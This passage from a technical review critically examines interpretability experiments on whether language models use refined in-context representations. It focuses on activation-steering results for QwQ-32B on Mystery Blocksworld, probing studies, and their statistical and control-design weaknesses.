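They first varied only where the list appeared. It was either part of the model's own unfinished response, which the model continued, or in the user's message, in which case the model had to give the next word in its reply, a few formatting tokens later. The models predicted valid words reliably when they continued the list but did poorly when they had to reply, even with longer lists. Yet the layout was as clear in the hidden states when the list was in the user's message, and if anything slightly clearer.

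Induction circuits are a plausible explanation. When the model continues the list, the current token is "apple", and an induction head can look up what followed "apple" before. When the model replies, the current token is a piece of formatting, so the model must take the extra step of finding the last word of the list before it can look up that word's neighbours.

In a second test, the list was followed by a few examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two rows below it, and the models had to apply the rule to a new word. Their best accuracy on the 4-by-4 grid was only around 40%. For the rule "one row below", naming any word seen beside the given one would score 33%. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates outright, some models scored above 75% on the same grid, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle.

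Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert (readable but unused). They also found that the layout was weaker in the words' hidden states when the words appeared in the examples of the rule than when they appeared in the list. The model may fail partly because the grid-like vectors don't carry over to the examples, where it needs them.

Neighbour mixing would predict this loss, because words in the examples no longer follow their neighbours. The loss is also a warning for research on refinement, which assumes that a word's later occurrences keep its acquired meaning. Here, a change in the kind of text was enough to weaken that meaning.

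### Do reasoning models do better?

Lepori and colleagues also gave the rule task to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, which can reason in writing before they answer. Some of them did much better than the open-weight models on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models were nearly perfect when the prompt stated the coordinates, so they too could learn the rule. When the researchers asked them to describe the structure behind a list, the models often named a grid of the right size, but the grading accepted such an answer even if the model had put the words in the wrong places. Telling the models the size of the grid, and that the rule mapped positions to positions, improved accuracy but didn't make it perfect.

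If written reasoning makes inert representations usable, removing it should lower accuracy. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning, the minimum allowed, often did, but turning off Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning sometimes raised accuracy a lot, particularly for predicting the next word on a line. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash then had to rely on its hidden states, which may have been better than its written reasoning. Since copying a neighbouring word is enough for that task, a long written analysis could also have given the model more chances to make a mistake. Outside researchers can't check either explanation without the weights, and newer models may behave differently.

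### Legal moves in hidden states and in outputs

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) found another mismatch between hidden states and outputs, in Blocksworld with its ordinary names. They trained three versions of Gemma 2 9B to write plans for puzzles with three to five blocks. One version learned from the shortest solutions, one from random legal moves, and one from random legal moves that never return to an earlier state. All three solved at least 97% of new puzzles of the same size.

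The researchers stopped each plan at a random step, appended every possible next action, legal or illegal, and recorded the hidden states at the action's tokens. From the middle layers onward, a simple classifier could separate legal from illegal actions almost perfectly in every version. The researchers then checked how often the model itself gave every legal action a higher probability than every illegal one.

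| Training plans | All legal actions ranked first | Solved with 6 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| random moves | 80% | 0% |
| random moves, no returns | 36% | 53% |
| shortest solutions | 9% | 59% |

The version trained on shortest solutions may use what it represents, even though it seems not to. Its training teaches it to predict the best next move, so a legal move that leads nowhere should get almost no probability. The model could use legality to rule out bad moves and still give a useless legal move as little probability as an illegal one. It also solved the most six-block puzzles, although its results varied widely between training runs, while the version with the best ranking solved none.

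The classifier also used hidden states from the action's own tokens, up to the closing bracket, whereas a model gives each token a probability before processing it. Some of the information the classifier used may have appeared too late to affect the probability of that action. This mismatch is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the representations have no effect. Emami and colleagues did not alter the hidden states, and they say it is unclear whether the models use these representations to plan.

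### How much carries over to Mystery Blocksworld?

There are good reasons to suspect that mixing affects the Blocksworld results as well. Kharlapenko and colleagues include the token before each action name in their averages, which adds some mixing to any done by the attention heads. Action names also follow regular patterns. In a sensible plan, putting a block down nearly always follows an unstacking move, because there is no point in picking a block up from the table only to put it back. In the Mystery prompts, "succumb" and "silence" both stand for putting down, so the line before either word will usually contain "from", as in "feast Block C from Block A". Attention could bring that pattern into the vectors for both words and make them more alike.

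But neighbour mixing can't explain as much here as it does on the grid. The grid plots compare words within one list, where "apple" always has the same neighbours, while the Blocksworld study compares words across namings, where the neighbours differ. "Attack" often appears near "province" and "planet", and "illuminate" near "essence" and "aura", which stand for the same two facts in another naming. Mixing in these unrelated words would not make "attack" and "illuminate" more similar. Only tokens that all namings share, such as "from", could do that, and centring already removes part of their effect. If "province" and "essence" had already become similar because they play the same role, mixing could pass this similarity on to the actions, but then the model would be spreading information about roles, much as refinement requires.

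A model also can't solve the puzzle just by copying pairs. On the grid, any word that followed "apple" before is a valid answer. In Blocksworld, "overcome Block A from Block C" may have followed "attack Block A" earlier in the trace but be illegal now because another block is on C. QwQ-32B solves 35% of the puzzles, so it must do more than copy pairs.

The model might refine its vectors without relying on them. Whenever it needs the conditions for attacking, it could attend back to the rule in the prompt that states them. This lookup only requires the hidden state at "attack" to match the earlier word "attack". It would be harder if the hidden state encoded only the word's role and not the word itself.

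Lepori and colleagues' negative results don't directly apply to QwQ-32B either. QwQ-32B continues its own text, as their models did when they performed well, and its prompt states the rules outright, much like the prompts that gave the coordinates. However, QwQ-32B's base model shows nearly the same change in its vectors and solves none of the Mystery puzzles. It may fail because the vectors don't affect its output, but its difficulty with long texts could also be the reason.

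On balance, mixing is a less convincing explanation for the Blocksworld similarities than for the grid, but it is just as unclear whether the model uses the new vectors. Two checks would help show whether mixing causes the similarities. Researchers could recompute the action vectors without the preceding token, which needs no new traces. They could also switch off QwQ-32B's previous-token heads while it reads existing traces, as Arditi did with Llama, and see whether the actions still group by role. Kharlapenko and colleagues report neither check. Testing whether the model uses the new vectors requires changing them while it works on a puzzle.

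## Does inserting refined representations raise accuracy?

QwQ-32B normally writes about 7,000 tokens before its vectors for "attack" and the other replaced words settle. Kharlapenko and colleagues inserted the settled vectors at around 2,000 tokens, an experiment they call positive steering. If the model relies on these vectors, it should solve more puzzles when it receives them early.

### A head start of 5,000 tokens

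The researchers took 40 puzzles that QwQ had solved in a given naming, all from the first 200 of their 300, and computed vectors for the four actions and five predicates at 7,000 tokens. Of these vectors, the centred in-naming representations come from the same naming as the puzzles to be steered, and the cross-naming representations are averages over all 14 namings. As a control, the researchers drew a random vector for each action and predicate and scaled it to the length of the in-naming one.

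The researchers used the other 100 puzzles for testing. They cut off QwQ's traces on these puzzles after 2,500 tokens and ran the model on the truncated traces. Wherever the name of an action or predicate occurred between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, they mixed the matching vector into the model's hidden state at one layer. The model then wrote the rest of the trace with no further edits. They repeated this at eight of the model's 64 layers, from layer 1 to layer 60, and compared the accuracy with that of unsteered runs.

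The text up to token 2,500 is the same with or without steering, so the edits can affect the answer only when later tokens attend to the edited positions in the layers above the edit. An edit at layer 60 can therefore act only through the last few layers.

This intervention is small because the model writes most of a typical trace after the edits, and its vectors keep changing as usual. Even if the model needs refined vectors to solve the puzzle, getting them 5,000 tokens early might not raise accuracy much.

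The benefit might be clearer in the length of the traces, since a model that already has good vectors could skip some exploration. Shorter traces could also raise accuracy by themselves, because some unsteered traces presumably hit the length limit. Kharlapenko and colleagues report the accuracy of the steered runs but not their length.

The figure of 40 solved puzzles can't be right for every naming. The researchers chose it because QwQ solved about 20% of Mystery puzzles on average, or 40 out of 200. But QwQ solved only 5% of the puzzles in the gardening naming, so 200 puzzles would give about ten solved traces. The in-naming vectors for the hardest namings probably come from much less data and are noisier.

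### The mixing formula

For a hidden state $h$ and an inserted vector $v$, the edit has two steps:

$$h' = s\,h + (1-s)\,v, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h' \cdot \frac{\|h\|}{\|h'\|}$$

The first step mixes the two vectors. The researchers set $s = \tfrac23$, so the mixture is two thirds original state and one third inserted vector. The second step rescales the mixture to the original state's length, so the edit changes only the state's direction.

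Take $h = (3,4)$ and $v = (4,-3)$, which both have length 5 and are at right angles. The mixture is

$$h' = \tfrac23(3,4) + \tfrac13(4,-3) \approx (3.33,\ 1.67),$$

with a length of about 3.73. Multiplying by $5/3.73$ gives $h_{\text{new}} \approx (4.47,\ 2.24)$. The cosine similarity with $v$ has gone from 0 to 0.45, while the similarity with the original state is still 0.89. The edited state therefore keeps most of what was there before.

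A shorter $v$ makes the edit weaker. If $v$ were half as long, $(2,-1.5)$, the same formula would raise the similarity only to 0.24. The real edits are probably weaker than the first example, because centring removes the large part that all the action vectors have in common, leaving a vector shorter than a full hidden state.

Cross-naming vectors are also shorter than typical in-naming ones, because averaging over namings cancels whatever differs between them. If the vectors for matching actions had a similarity of 0.5 between any two namings, the average over 14 namings would be about 73% as long as a typical in-naming vector. Kharlapenko and colleagues matched the random vectors to the in-naming length but mention no adjustment for the cross-naming vectors. Steering with cross-naming vectors was therefore probably a weaker edit as well as a more abstract one.

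### The average gain

The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the unsteered runs, in percentage points, averaged over the 14 namings.

| Layer | Inserted vectors | Mean gain | Standard error | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | in-naming | 1.57 | 0.84 | 0.042 |
| 20 | cross-naming | 1.79 | 0.97 | 0.044 |
| 20 | random | −0.36 | 1.08 | 0.627 |
| 30 | in-naming | 0.64 | 1.29 | 0.313 |
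| 30 | cross-naming | 1.36 | 1.20 | 0.139 |
| 40 | in-naming | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.274 |
| 40 | cross-naming | 1.43 | 0.64 | 0.021 |
| 50 | in-naming | 0.36 | 1.01 | 0.365 |
| 50 | cross-naming | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.075 |

The largest gain, 1.79 points, amounts to 25 more solved puzzles out of about 1,400. Without steering, the model solved about 350.

The researchers treated each naming as one observation and divided the mean gain by its standard error, which measures how much the mean would vary by chance. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this high if steering had no effect on average. Three of the eight results for refined vectors are significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The tests are one-sided, so only a gain counts as evidence. This choice is defensible because the researchers predicted a gain, but a two-sided test would double the p-values and leave only the cross-naming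 result at layer 40 below 0.05.

Running eight tests also makes a lucky result more likely. If steering did nothing and the tests were independent, at least one of the eight p-values would fall below 0.05 about a third of the time. To account for this, the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving $0.05/8 \approx 0.006$. None of the eight p-values is close to that.

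The correction is strict, though, and doesn't take into account that all eight gains are positive. That would happen once in 256 tries if each gain were an independent coin flip, but the gains are not independent, because every condition uses the same puzzles and is compared with the same unsteered runs. If those runs happened to go badly, all eight gains would look too high. The random vectors at layer 20 were compared with the same runs and scored slightly below them, which is some reassurance that the unsteered runs were not unusually bad.

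A better question is whether refined vectors do better than random ones. Kharlapenko and colleagues test both against the unsteered runs and point out that only the refined vectors give a significant gain. But a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. At layer 20, the cross-naming vectors beat the random ones by 2.15 points. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of that difference would be

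$$\sqrt{0.97^2 + 1.08^2} \approx 1.45,$$

and the one-sided p-value would be around 0.08. The shared unsteered runs probably make the errors move together, in which case the difference is more precise than this. Comparing the two conditions naming by naming would settle it, and the researchers don't report that test.

The choice of $s$ is another reason for caution. The researchers tried values from 0.5 to 0.9 with in-naming vectors at layer 20, the same setting in which they then reported a significant gain. They chose $\tfrac23$ because its effect was steadier across namings, even though $\tfrac45$ gave a slightly higher mean, so the bias is probably mild. Still, it makes the layer 40 result, which they didn't tune for, somewhat more convincing than the two at layer 20.

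Cross-naming vectors had a higher mean than in-naming vectors at all four layers in the table, which Kharlapenko and colleagues take as evidence that the useful part is abstract. But the differences are 0.2 to 0.9 points, smaller than the standard errors. Differences this small might also arise because cross-naming vectors are shorter, since a slightly gentler edit ($s = \tfrac45$) in the sweep did at least as well with in-naming vectors.

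Overall, the averages lean toward a small real benefit of perhaps one or two points, without establishing one.

### How much do results vary by chance?

Multiplying the standard errors by $\sqrt{14}$ gives the standard deviation of the gains across namings. For in-naming vectors, this is between 3.1 and 4.8 points, depending on the layer. It is between 2.3 and 4.5 points for cross-naming vectors, and 4.0 points for random vectors at layer 20.

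Variation of this size could come from chance alone. Suppose steering changes the outcome on $D$ of the 100 puzzles in a naming, and each change is equally likely to be a new success or a new failure. The net gain then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{D}$ points. For a spread of 3 to 5 points, steering would need to change the outcome on only 9 to 25 puzzles.

Seeing that many changes would not be surprising. QwQ ran with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and should in theory give the same trace every time. In practice, computers round the numbers they add, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the hardware and the number of prompts processed at once. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case where a model's two leading candidates for the next token had probabilities of 46.65% and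 46.64%. A tiny rounding difference can reverse that order, and the rest of the trace may then differ.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, using greedy decoding and vLLM, the same inference software as the Blocksworld study. Across the 12 set-ups, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on a small set of competition problems and about 1 point on a set of 500 problems. The non-reasoning models varied less. Du, Khan and Zhou (2026) found in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that changing only the 16-bit number format, on the same hardware, led to different outputs for between 49% and 100% of prompts.

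An inserted vector is a much larger disturbance than a rounding error, so we should expect steered and unsteered traces to diverge soon after token 2,500 even if the vector contains nothing useful. Kharlapenko and colleagues knew about the instability and used many namings to average it out. They could also have repeated the unsteered runs to see how many puzzles change outcome without steering. Each experiment took tens of minutes with their software, so several repetitions per condition would have been practical, and averaging four runs would halve the noise from run-to-run variation.

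### From 33% to 43%

The overview at the start of the study gives a rise in accuracy from 33% to 43%, which is far larger than the averages. This result is for only the original naming, with "attack" and "feast", at whichever of layers 20, 30, 40 and 50 gave the highest accuracy.

The researchers report the best of the four layers for every naming.

| Pick up / put down | Unsteered accuracy | Best in-naming gain | Best cross-naming gain |
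|---|---|---|---|
| whisper / banish | 48% | +6 | +6 |
| illuminate / silence | 47% | +5 | +5 |
| summon / dismiss | 34% | +4 | +4 |
| attack / succumb | 33% | +10 | +11 |
| decode / hibernate | 26% | +5 | +7 |
| swim / fire | 25% | +3 | +3 |
| construct / demolish | 25% | +2 | +1 |
| whisper / calculate | 24% | −1 | +1 |
| question / resolve | 24% | +2 | +2 |
| explore / ripen | 19% | +2 | +3 |
| broadcast / receive | 16% | +6 | +2 |
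| prosecute / acquit | 14% | 0 | +2 |
| harvest / ignite | 11% | +2 | +4 |
| plant / harvest | 5% | +9 | +5 |

These gains average 3.9 points for in-naming vectors and 4.0 for cross-naming vectors, though no single layer had an average gain above 1.8. Picking the best of several noisy results gives a high number even when there is no effect. The expected maximum of four draws from a normal distribution is 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, according to a University of Washington table of order statistics. With a standard deviation of 3 to 5 points and no real effect, the best of four layers would show an average gain of about 3 to 5 points.

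That calculation treats the four layers as independent, but they are all compared with the same unsteered runs. Some of the noise therefore raises or lowers all four results together, which doesn't add to the expected gain from picking the best layer. If half the variance is shared, the expected gain from noise falls to between 2 and 3.5 points. A real gain of about one point at every layer would bring the total close to the reported 4. The best-of-four figures are therefore compatible with the small average benefit but add almost no evidence for it.

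The same reasoning applies to the headline result, since the original naming had the largest gain of the 14. That result is the best of 56 (14 namings at four layers each). *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives an expected distance of 4.5 standard deviations between the highest and lowest of 50 draws, so the highest should be about 2.25 above the mean. With a standard deviation of 4 points, that is 9 points from luck alone, compared with reported maxima of 10 and 11.

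Kharlapenko and colleagues read the table differently. They suggest that some namings respond to steering more than others, and at different layers, which may be why the average gain is low compared with the gains of up to 10 points. This could be true, but noise could produce the same results. To check, they could choose the best layer for each naming on half of the test puzzles and measure the gain on the other half, where a layer preference would persist if it were real but not if it were due to chance.

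The pattern across namings gives little support to the idea that refined vectors supply an understanding the model lacks. If they did, the hardest namings should gain the most. The gardening naming fits this prediction, with accuracy rising from 5% to 14% with in-naming vectors, but the courtroom naming gained nothing from them. The four namings with the highest unsteered accuracy gained more than 6 points on average, compared with about 4 for the four lowest and between 2 and 3 for the six in the middle.

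In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B solve arithmetic word problems step by step and saved its hidden states. They then asked for an immediate answer to the same problem and patched the prompt, overwriting its last hidden state at one layer with a saved one. Without patching, the model answered 8.7% of the problems correctly. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch led to the correct answer, but the researchers tried every token of the solution at about half of the layers. The average success rate of a patch was between 18% and 33%, depending on the layer. This is well above 8.7%, so patching clearly had an effect, but a patch chosen in advance would succeed far less often than 99.5% of the time.

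### Random vectors can help too

Random vectors also raised QwQ's accuracy when inserted in the early layers, up to about layer 10. Kharlapenko and colleagues think the noise disrupts the ordinary meanings of the replaced words, which would otherwise mislead the model. Early layers seem to represent mainly the word itself, so an edit there would weaken the violent meaning of "attack" before later layers could use it.

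The problem with this explanation is that the noise covers so little of the text. The prompt and the first 1,500 tokens of the trace keep their original hidden states, and so does every mention of "attack" after token 2,500. The misleading meaning is therefore still available at most of the places where the model could encounter it. Ordinary meanings also seem to be only part of the problem, since the namings with invented words such as "flixate" were not especially easy.

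Those invented words would make a good test of the explanation because they have no ordinary meaning to disrupt. If the explanation is right, adding random vectors to them at early layers should not help. Another test would be to add the same amount of noise to words such as "block" or "then". If that helped equally, the benefit would have to come from disturbing the model in general.

Random vectors have had mixed results in other steering experiments. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) added vectors derived from a language model to Qwen2.5-VL, a model that also takes images. Average accuracy was 66.6% without steering, 68.3% with the real vectors and 66.4% with random vectors of the same length at the same layers. The gain was about as small as in QwQ, but the random vectors had almost no effect.

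Random vectors had more effect in *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies vectors that make a model switch between Chinese and English. The real vectors were always more effective than random ones of the same length, but the random ones also pushed some larger Qwen models noticeably toward English. The paper sensibly concludes that a vector should be judged against the model's general sensitivity to disturbance, without assuming that random vectors do nothing. Similarly, when Mehrafarin and colleagues took the patches that had produced a correct answer and replaced the hidden states with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of the patches still produced a correct answer.

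So for QwQ, a gain over the unsteered runs at layers 1 to 10 can't be attributed to anything the refined vectors encode. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that refined vectors did much better than random ones from layer 20 onward. In-naming vectors also did noticeably worse just before layer 20, and the action vectors begin to group by role at about layer 20. The researchers infer that the gains from that layer onward come from meaningful content. The timing fits this inference, but the standard errors are about a point, so the dip and recovery are not strong evidence for a change in what the vectors do.

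### Giving words the wrong vectors

To test whether the match between word and vector matters, Kharlapenko and colleagues also ran a shuffled control with the in-naming vectors. They reassigned the vectors within each naming and kept the new assignment throughout. For example, "attack" might get the vector for stacking and "overcome" the vector for putting down. They kept the window, the mixing scale and the rescaling the same.

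Shuffled vectors raised accuracy in roughly the first five layers and lowered it between about layers 5 and 20. From layer 30 onward they raised it again, by about as much as the correct vectors did.

The drop in the middle layers is the experiment's best evidence that the vectors' content matters. At layer 20, correct in-naming vectors raised accuracy by 1.57 points, while the same vectors on the wrong words lowered it. Both sets have the same lengths and come from the same traces, so a general disturbance can't explain the difference. However, the researchers ran this control on fewer namings and layers, call it exploratory, and give no significance test for it.

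The gains from layer 30 onward are harder to reconcile with their account. If later layers use the inserted vector as the word's role, inserting the vector for stacking at "attack" should lower accuracy. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that the action vectors share structural components, so that even a mismatched vector can sometimes help.

The simplest form of this is unlikely, because centring removes anything that all four vectors share. Two of the vectors can still have something in common, as those for stacking and unstacking do, but a shuffle would only sometimes give a word the vector of the word most closely related to it.

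With a consistent shuffle, every mention of "attack" still gets the same vector, and a different one from "succumb". This might help the model keep the words apart, or weaken their ordinary meanings, without providing any information about what the actions do. Alternatively, neither the correct nor the shuffled vectors may have had any effect. The correct in-naming vectors gained only 0.64, 0.57 and 0.36 points at layers 30, 40 and 50, none of them distinguishable from zero, and the shuffled vectors did equally well.

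The text of the shuffled runs could be better evidence than their accuracy. After "attack" receives the vector for stacking, for instance, the model might write that attacking a block requires holding it first. Researchers could count such errors and check whether they match the shuffle. A match would be far more specific evidence than a change of a point or two in accuracy. Kharlapenko and colleagues don't report looking for such errors.

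### Is it the refinement that helps?

Even if the correct vectors do help, refinement may not be the reason. The inserted vectors come from late in the traces, but they are also averages over many mentions in many traces. Averaging removes variation specific to a single sentence, so the result may be a clearer signal than any one hidden state, early or late.

The study did not compare these vectors with earlier ones. The researchers could compute vectors from the same solved traces at 2,000 tokens and insert them in the same way. If these helped as much as the ones from 7,000 tokens, the benefit would come from averaging or some other property of the vectors rather than from the change along the trace. If the gain was larger for vectors taken later in the trace and levelled off at around 7,000 tokens, as the similarities do, that would link the change in representations much more closely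 to the gain in accuracy.

Because the vectors come only from solved puzzles, they might also encode that the trace is going well. Centring should remove most of this signal, because it would presumably be present at every action name. It is also doubtful that the signal would help. *ChainSearch* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) trained a very small model, with 3 million parameters, on a game of combining six numbers to reach a target. The model could abandon a line of attempts and go back. Simple classifiers could predict from its hidden states whether it would end with a correct answer. By the end of the trace, they ranked a correct trace above an incorrect one about 94% of the time.

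Nwadike and colleagues then steered the model along these directions, along differences between the average states of correct and incorrect traces, and along vectors optimized to make correct answers more likely. None of these interventions consistently improved its reasoning. A model this small may behave differently from QwQ, and a signal for "on the right track" is not the same as an encoding of what "attack" does. Still, as this result illustrates, adding more of the useful-looking information in a hidden state often fails to improve reasoning.

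### Transfer to a new naming

Kharlapenko and colleagues take the gains from cross-naming vectors as evidence that the encodings transfer between vocabularies. However, the cross-naming average again includes the naming being tested, so the gains don't show that the encodings transfer to a new naming.

This matters less here than for the similarity curves. The tested naming supplies only one fourteenth of the average, and the mixing formula adds the inserted vector in proportion, so steering with cross-naming vectors adds about a fourteenth as much of the naming's own vector as in-naming steering does. If the cross-naming gains are real, that small an amount is unlikely to produce them by itself, and most of the effect would have to come from the other 13 namings.

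The researchers could check this with the five extra namings they left out of the steering experiments. Inserting the average vectors from the original 14 namings into those five would test whether the vectors transfer to words that didn't influence them.

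## Does removing or replacing refined representations lower accuracy?

Positive steering gave QwQ-32B refined vectors earlier than it would have formed them, to test whether having more of them helps. Removing the vectors tests whether the model needs them. A model could need the vectors but gain nothing from more because it already has enough.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes a common removal test called amnesic probing, in which researchers delete the information about some property from the hidden states. If the model then does much worse at a task, the deleted information contributed to its performance. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that removal can reveal a dependence that insertion misses. When a behaviour requires two parts, breaking either one destroys it, but repairing only one doesn't restore it. To choose a legal move in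 Mystery Blocksworld, a model plausibly needs both the role of "attack" and the current positions of the blocks. A better vector for "attack" won't help if the model has lost track of the blocks, but a worse one could ruin a trace that was going well.

Kharlapenko and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind, symbolic patching and negative steering. Both edit the hidden states at the names of actions and predicates between tokens 2,000 and 4,000 of the trace, and use a shuffled control.

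### Replacing each word with its role

In symbolic patching, the researchers overwrite the hidden states of each action name at every layer up to a chosen end layer, which they varied between 10 and 30. The new vector is

$$r_{\text{symbolic}}[a] = \bar r_{\text{mean}} + s\,\bar r_a,$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the cross-naming representation of action $a$, $\bar r_{\text{mean}}$ is a mean over all the actions, and $s$ is a scale. They treat the predicates the same way. The mean supplies what the actions have in common, and the scaled term supplies what sets this one apart. (The paper describes the mean as an average of the centred vectors, which would be zero, so it presumably comes from the vectors before centring.)

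The edit is meant to remove anything specific to the word "attack" and leave only the role of picking up a block. If the model can continue with these vectors, its later computation can work from an abstract encoding.

Matched vectors led to higher accuracy than shuffled ones at both scales the researchers tried. They plot the difference without giving numbers, but the axis runs from −1 to 4 percentage points, so the difference can't be much more than 4 points at any end layer. If they used the same 1,400 or so puzzles as for positive steering, 4 points would be about 56 puzzles.

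### Does accuracy survive the replacement?

According to the study's abstract, symbolic vectors can replace many of the original encodings "with minimal performance loss". Measuring that loss requires comparing patched runs with unpatched ones, but the researchers report only the difference between matched and shuffled patching.

That difference can occur even if patching in matched vectors greatly lowers accuracy. Suppose the model solves 25% of the puzzles without patching. If it solves 24% with matched vectors and 21% with shuffled ones, the difference is 3 points, and matched vectors lower accuracy by 1 point. If it solves 13% and 10%, the difference is still 3 points, but matched vectors lower accuracy by 12 points, almost half of the original 25%.

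The researchers chose the shuffled comparison because the model "maintained reasonable accuracy" even when they replaced all the actions with a single vector. They don't report that accuracy. The paper gives this result only half a sentence, but it is the hardest one to reconcile with the claim that the model relies on refined vectors.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing many different hidden states with their average deletes the information that varies among them and keeps the information they share. If one vector replaces all four actions, the edited states can still show that an action occurs at this point in the text, but not which one. If QwQ does reasonably well without that information, then similar results with symbolic vectors are not evidence that it uses the roles they encode.

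The single-vector run would also be a useful reference point for the shuffled control.

| Vector placed at "attack" | What it encodes about the role |
|---|---|
| matched | the correct role |
| single vector for all actions | no particular role |
| shuffled | a wrong role |

Matched patching could beat shuffled patching because the correct role helps or because a wrong role does harm. The correct role would be helping if accuracy with the single vector were close to accuracy with shuffled vectors, and a wrong role would be doing harm if it were close to accuracy with matched vectors. The researchers evidently ran this condition in some form, so they could report its accuracy without extra work.

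### Scales of 10 and 20

Kharlapenko and colleagues wanted the symbolic vectors to stay close to what the model normally computes, but they multiplied the part that distinguishes the actions by 10 or 20. Averaging over 14 namings shortens the vectors, so some enlargement makes sense. If the vectors for matching actions had a similarity of 0.5 between namings, a scale of about 1.4 would restore their typical length. Even if the namings had nothing in common, a scale of 3.7 would be enough to restore it.

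In the earlier worked example, a larger scale can nearly reverse the symbolic vector's direction relative to the original vector. The common mean over the two namings is $(7, 6.5)$, and the cross-naming vector for stacking is $(-2,-1)$. With $s=1$, the symbolic vector is $(5, 5.5)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the original vector for "overcome", $(7,4)$. With $s=10$, it is $(-13,-3.5)$, and the similarity is −0.97. In real hidden states, the common part may be much larger relative to the differences, which would weaken this effect. The study doesn't report the lengths of the common part and the differences, so we can't check.

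The scale also undermines the purpose of the replacement, because the tested naming makes up one fourteenth of the cross-naming average. That mattered little in positive steering, but after multiplying by 10, the replacement for "attack" contains $10/14$, or 71%, of that word's own centred vector. After multiplying by 20, it contains 143%. So the edit doesn't remove what is specific to the word, though it does mix in equal amounts from 13 other namings.

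In the shuffled control, "attack" gets the vector for a different word, such as "overcome", at the same strength. The matched vectors may therefore do better partly because they preserve the identity of the original word. Leaving the tested naming out of the average would remove this problem, and a scale between 1 and 4 would make the result easier to interpret.

### Subtracting the refined vectors

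In negative steering, the researchers subtracted an action's centred in-naming representation from its hidden states. They took these vectors at the 4,000-token mark, the end of the editing window, when they considered the vectors close to their settled values. Subtracting the correct vectors gave lower accuracy than subtracting shuffled ones, by 2.3 ± 0.99 percentage points when they edited layers 10 to 20 and by 2.9 ± 1.06 points for layers 10 to 30.

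If the ranges are standard errors over 14 namings, as elsewhere in the study, the two-sided p-values are about 0.04 and 0.02. The smaller one stays below 0.05 even when doubled to allow for the two attempts. This is stronger statistical evidence than any of the averages from positive steering. The effect is also fairly large, since QwQ solves only about a quarter of these puzzles without steering, and a drop of 2.9 points is more than a tenth of that.

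It is less clear that the subtraction removed refinement. In the lower edited layers, where the action vectors don't yet group by role, the vector for "attack" presumably encodes mostly which word it is. Subtracting it could therefore make the model confuse "attack" with "succumb", which would hurt even a solver that looks up each rule in the prompt and never refines anything. A more specific test would subtract only the change along the trace, which is the vector at 4,000 tokens minus the vector for the same word near the start.

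The size of the subtraction is another problem. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) place interventions on a scale where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal, and −1 is the signal for the opposite case. They point out that researchers who simply delete or replace part of a model rarely know where their intervention falls on this scale.

Negative steering may push the role's strength far below zero, because the edit at layer 10 carries over to layer 11, where the researchers subtract the role again. If the role had the same direction at every layer and they subtracted it in full each time, the hidden state would contain the role at −10 times its original strength after eleven layers. Later layers may undo some of this, and the researchers may have used a smaller dose, but they don't list a scale for the subtraction in their settings. The drop in accuracy could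 come from a strong signal that "attack" is not the picking-up move, rather than from a missing signal.

### Why shuffled subtraction is not neutral

A control for removal should disturb the model as much as the removal does, but leave the information being tested intact. Shuffled subtraction doesn't do this because the centred vectors sum to zero, so the vectors for different actions point partly away from each other and subtracting one can strengthen another.

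Suppose the four vectors each have length 1 and are spread out as evenly as possible, so that any two have a cosine similarity of −1/3. Let $v_1$ be the vector for picking up and $v_2$ the one for putting down. Before the edit, the role part of the hidden state at "attack" is $v_1$. Subtracting the correct vector leaves nothing. Subtracting the wrong one leaves $v_1 - v_2$, whose component along the correct role is

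$$(v_1 - v_2)\cdot v_1 = 1 - \left(-\tfrac13\right) = \tfrac43.$$

The table gives the component along each role.

| Hidden state at "attack" | Pick up | Put down | Stack | Unstack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the edit | 1 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| after subtracting "pick up" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| after subtracting "put down" | 4/3 | −4/3 | 0 | 0 |

So the control makes the correct role a third stronger. It also does some damage, since the edited vector is longer than the original and its cosine similarity to $v_1$ is only 0.82. But a later layer that selects the role with the largest component would still select the right one.

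If accuracy rose and fell in proportion to the strength of the correct role, the correct subtraction would lower it by one unit and the shuffled subtraction would raise it by a third of a unit. A quarter of the measured gap would then come from the control, so about 2.2 of the 2.9 points would be a real loss and 0.7 a gain in the control runs. The proportion would be the same for larger doses. This is only a rough guide, because accuracy may not respond so evenly.

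The real vectors are also less symmetric. The vectors for stacking and unstacking are similar, so subtracting one could weaken the other, and the control's effect depends on which words swap vectors. The shuffle might also leave some words with their own vector. If the researchers drew every possible assignment equally often, including the correct one, the strengthening and weakening would cancel out on average, but the study doesn't specify whether they did.

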